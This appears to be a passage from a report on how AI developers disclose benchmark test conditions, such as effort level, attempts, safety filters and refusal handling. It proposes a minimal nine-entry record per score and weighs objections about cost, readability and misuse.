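Only scattered individual documents are available for 2026. They include two technical reports, *Atria Dawn* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), that put their test settings in an appendix. The table shows where to find some of the conditions and includes Google's 2025 report for comparison.

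| Document | Conditions given | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | usual effort and attempt count for Mythos 5 | caption of the summary table |
| | Fable 5's use of a fallback | footnote to the summary table |
| | exceptions to the usual effort | sections on single benchmarks |
| OpenAI, card for GPT-5.4 | attempts and counting rule for three cybersecurity tests | description of each test |
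| OpenAI, launch post for GPT-6.2 | effort and relative cost for the comparison of Astra and Sol on FrontierCode | main text |
| Google, report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | confidence intervals for a virology test | with the results |
| *Atria Dawn* | effort, time limits and attempts for various benchmarks | appendix |
| *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* | reasoning mode and turn limit for an agent benchmark | appendix |

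In this small sample, the document often states the conditions, but not near the score, as with the effort level behind Mythos 5's Terminal-Bench score. Reporting is less complete for scores taken from competitors, for which Anthropic's card sometimes gives no effort level.

Some entries are also too vague to show what the tester did. The appendix to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* states that all models ran in reasoning mode, but this doesn't specify the reasoning level for models that have several. *Atria Dawn* allows "at most two attempts" at each task of one benchmark, a phrase that doesn't specify when a second attempt is allowed. The score is close to pass@1 if a second attempt follows only a crash of the test software, but closer to pass@2 if it follows any failure.

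### A minimal record for one score

Nine entries would tell readers most of what they need to decide whether two scores on the same benchmark version belong to one series. Here they are for Fable 5's 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Anthropic published in June 2026:

| Entry | What is known | What Anthropic leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5 | |
| Effort | high | whether it chose this level before seeing any scores |
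| Token or time limit | the benchmark sets a time limit for each task | |
| Safeguards and their date | filters on, in a version no later than June 9, 2026 | |
| Treatment of refusals | Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of attempts | how many of those attempts succeeded |
| Attempts | five at each of 89 tasks | |
| Rule for combining them | mean of all attempts | |
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent | |
| Interval | about 81% to 88%, calculated from 445 attempts | |

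The most serious omission is the number of successes after a handover. With that number, readers could calculate Fable 5's score under any of the three ways of counting a refusal.

The interval in the table comes from the simple formula that treats all 445 attempts as independent. A report should name the method it used, because the choice affects the interval's width. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate a more elaborate statistical model, and found that in many cases this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

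When a developer chose the reasoning effort level matters, as well as which level it chose. A developer that fixed the level in advance can briefly say so, and one that tried all five levels can report the other four scores. NAAIMES similarly tells testers to record the settings they tried and discarded.

### Objections to reporting the conditions separately

Developers can reasonably object to the cost of testing every combination. Testing five effort levels with filters on and off, at five attempts per task, would take 4,450 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ten times as many as Anthropic's single configuration. Changing only one condition at a time would reduce this to six configurations and 2,670 attempts but would miss interactions, such as filters interrupting more attempts at higher effort. NAAIMES does not specify which practices a tester with little money should prioritize.

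This is a strong argument against requiring a full grid, but not against labelling the runs a developer has already made, which takes almost no extra work. Testers can also repeat only the tests where repeats matter. Five attempts at every item in Artificial Analysis's index would mean 25,780 attempts per model. The firm makes 6,252 by repeating only the smaller benchmarks. Agent tasks cost far more than factual questions, so the saving in money is probably smaller than these counts suggest.

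Buyers may also give up on a table with nine entries for every score. The paper *Evaluation Cards* criticizes existing checklists on similar grounds, saying they demand a lot of attention, duplicate work between teams and don't produce comparable records. It proposes a standard format with an interface that shows different readers what they need. It also notes that most earlier proposals of this kind were never turned into software that people could use.

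A single line may be enough for buyers, such as "84.3% ± 3.4, high effort, filters on, Opus 4.8 finished 21% of attempts, mean of five." The remaining entries can go in a file for specialists. Leaving out all the conditions would make the number easier to read and easier to misuse. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results are increasingly used in certification, legal compliance and insurance decisions, and asks NIST to take account of readers without technical training. An insurer pricing the risk of a deployed agent needs to know whether the score came from the deployed system.

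The objection about misuse is more serious than the one about workload. Attackers can use results with the filters off to identify which models are worth breaking into or stealing, and a detailed account of the elicitation might help them get the same performance. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. They recommend that the developer leave those out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

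That solution works for prompts, test questions and methods of attack. Developers don't need it for the fact that the filters were off, which gives an attacker no instructions. Withholding the unfiltered score can mislead readers, because a report with only filtered results can make a model look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around the filters. If even the score is too sensitive, a developer can publish the test condition and have the outside body confirm whether the result crossed a given risk threshold. This depends on that body having enough time and access to check, which a published statement alone doesn't guarantee.

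Finally, rankings need one number per entry, which an operator can produce by choosing a rule and applying it to every entry. This gives an answer to readers who want to know which model is best and may see nine conditions as a way of avoiding the question. The operator can print the rule at the top of the list, for example "highest effort, filters on, refusals count as failures, mean of three attempts", so that readers with another purpose can tell that the order may not suit them. An operator can also rank each effort level separately, as Arena does.
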